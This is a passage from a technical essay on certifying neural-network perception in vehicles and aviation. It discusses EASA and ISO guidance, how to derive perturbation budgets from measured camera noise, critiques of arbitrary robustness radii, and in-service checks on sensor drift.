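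Aviation rules are also unfinished. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the comment period had closed, but EASA had not yet published its response or a second proposal with requirements for specific domains. In June, EASA also opened a new issue of its concept paper on AI for comment. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), under EASA's approach developers must define an ODD for the part of the system that contains the network and use it to select and prepare the data. This requirement mainly concerns whether the test images represent the ODD.

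A carmaker would also consult ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, and ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. No general standard can set the perturbation budget for a particular camera, because the noise at the network's input depends on the sensor, the gain and the processing in that vehicle.

No published derivation appears to go from sensor measurements through a certificate to a safety claim. The work on Elbit's wildfire detector nearly covers the first two steps, but its verification doesn't show how often a real fire would fall outside the ranges it covers. Cheng and colleagues' contract between sensor and network designers starts from a maximum error that the sensor designers have to supply. Seferis and colleagues sketch the step from certified radii to an acceptance criterion for the operational design domain but don't specify the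 required radius.

### Is an arbitrary radius still useful?

Researchers can compare networks at a radius unrelated to any sensor. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 allowed this even for domains too irregular for a stability test to establish that a network works properly. The draft of part 3 covers a related technique, which estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's answer, and recommends using it only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of robustness. But Bosman and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits showed that the result of a comparison can also depend on the radius. An engineer who picks a network by its result at 8/255 may therefore get the worse one for a camera that needs a radius of 3/255.

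Some engineers may also want a fixed radius as a margin against unforeseen disturbances, which is reasonable because a measured budget covers only what someone thought to measure. Delseny and colleagues likewise distinguish known perturbations, which developers can specify, from unknown ones, which make robustness hard to demonstrate. But a margin has to be added to a requirement. A radius of 8 grey levels leaves a margin of 3 if the measured noise requires a radius of 5, but no margin if it requires 12. The extra 3 grey levels also help only against disturbances that change pixels slightly, not against a sticker or a patch of glare.

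Critics think such certificates create false assurance. Delseny and colleagues regard norm balls as an inadequate measure of similarity between images, and they reject comparing the robustness of critical systems by counting the adversarial examples found at a given distance. Developers also have an incentive to choose a convenient radius. Suppose a network is certifiably robust on 95% of test images at 2 grey levels and on 40% at 8. Its developer can truthfully report "95% certified" by choosing 2, and a buyer who doesn't know what radius the camera's noise requires can't tell whether the figure is relevant. Measuring that noise lets the buyer set the required radius instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

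Gariel and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to measured budgets. They argue that engineers understand the physics of radar well enough to model every step of detection, but that camera images depend on too many unknowns, such as lighting and weather, for a practical model. They therefore favour testing the trained network statistically over the whole operational domain. They also note that some desirable properties, such as good performance in all weather, are difficult or impossible to specify formally.

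This objection is stronger for the scene than for the sensor. Nobody can model every street, but engineers can model shot noise, read noise and mounting angles with a few measured numbers, much as they would for a radar. A safety argument can use the measured budget for the sensor and statistical tests for the scene, as in the traffic-sign fragment. Fog and raindrops lie in between, because models of them exist but may not match real weather. An arbitrary radius is adequate for choosing between training methods early in a project, when the camera may not exist yet, but it should not appear in the final argument unless measurements support it.

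### Keeping the budget valid on the road

A measurement describes the camera on the day of the test. To rely on it for years, the manufacturer has to detect when a vehicle leaves the measured conditions. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a similar requirement for networks in operation: developers must regularly collect data that represent the network's current use and check it against the original thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. For a perturbation budget, the vehicle would also have to check the sensor itself:

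| What may change | How the vehicle could check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read noise and dark current | Spread of readings from pixels under an opaque cover, which many sensors have | Changes in how pixels respond to light |
| Gain, exposure time and temperature | Values stored with every frame | A faulty thermometer |
| Mounting angles | Online calibration against lidar or other cameras | Errors smaller than the method's own |
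| Focus, dirt and windscreen | Sharpness of edges on road markings and known signs | The difference between a dirty lens and fog |
| Image pipeline and network | Software versions and checksums | The effect of an approved change on the noise |

Noise is the easiest of these to monitor. One frame from 10,000 covered pixels gives the standard deviation of the dark noise to within about 0.7%, so a single frame is enough to detect a 5% rise. Readings from covered pixels also provide a test of the assumption about rare errors. If dark noise follows a normal distribution, an error beyond 6.5 standard deviations should occur about once in 12 billion readings, or roughly every 12 hours at 30 frames a second. Several in an hour would show that rare errors are more common than the budget assumes.

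Mounting angles are harder to measure. Even the best published online calibration has an average error almost as large as the example's tolerance of 0.1 degrees, so a single estimate can't show whether a camera is within tolerance. Averaging many estimates reduces random errors but not an error that the method repeats every time.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest another check, in which the vehicle trusts the network only when the input falls inside a verified region. This could work well for a classifier with a few numerical inputs. A traffic-sign crop, however, would almost never fall within 12 grey levels of a stored test image, because the background and the sign's exact position differ each time, so the check would reject nearly every sign. Developers could instead use a detector for unusual images, but Delseny and colleagues describe reliable detection as an open problem for images and other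 inputs with many values. They cite research in which models trained to recognise familiar data assigned high probability to some unfamiliar images.

When a check fails, the vehicle can treat the sign as unread, slow down or hand over to a driver. The safety argument then depends on how often the checks miss a problem. Suppose a camera exceeds its permitted gain in 5% of frames and the monitor misses 1% of those cases. In every million frames, 500 would be outside the budget and undetected, compared with the one in a million that the engineers allowed for noise.
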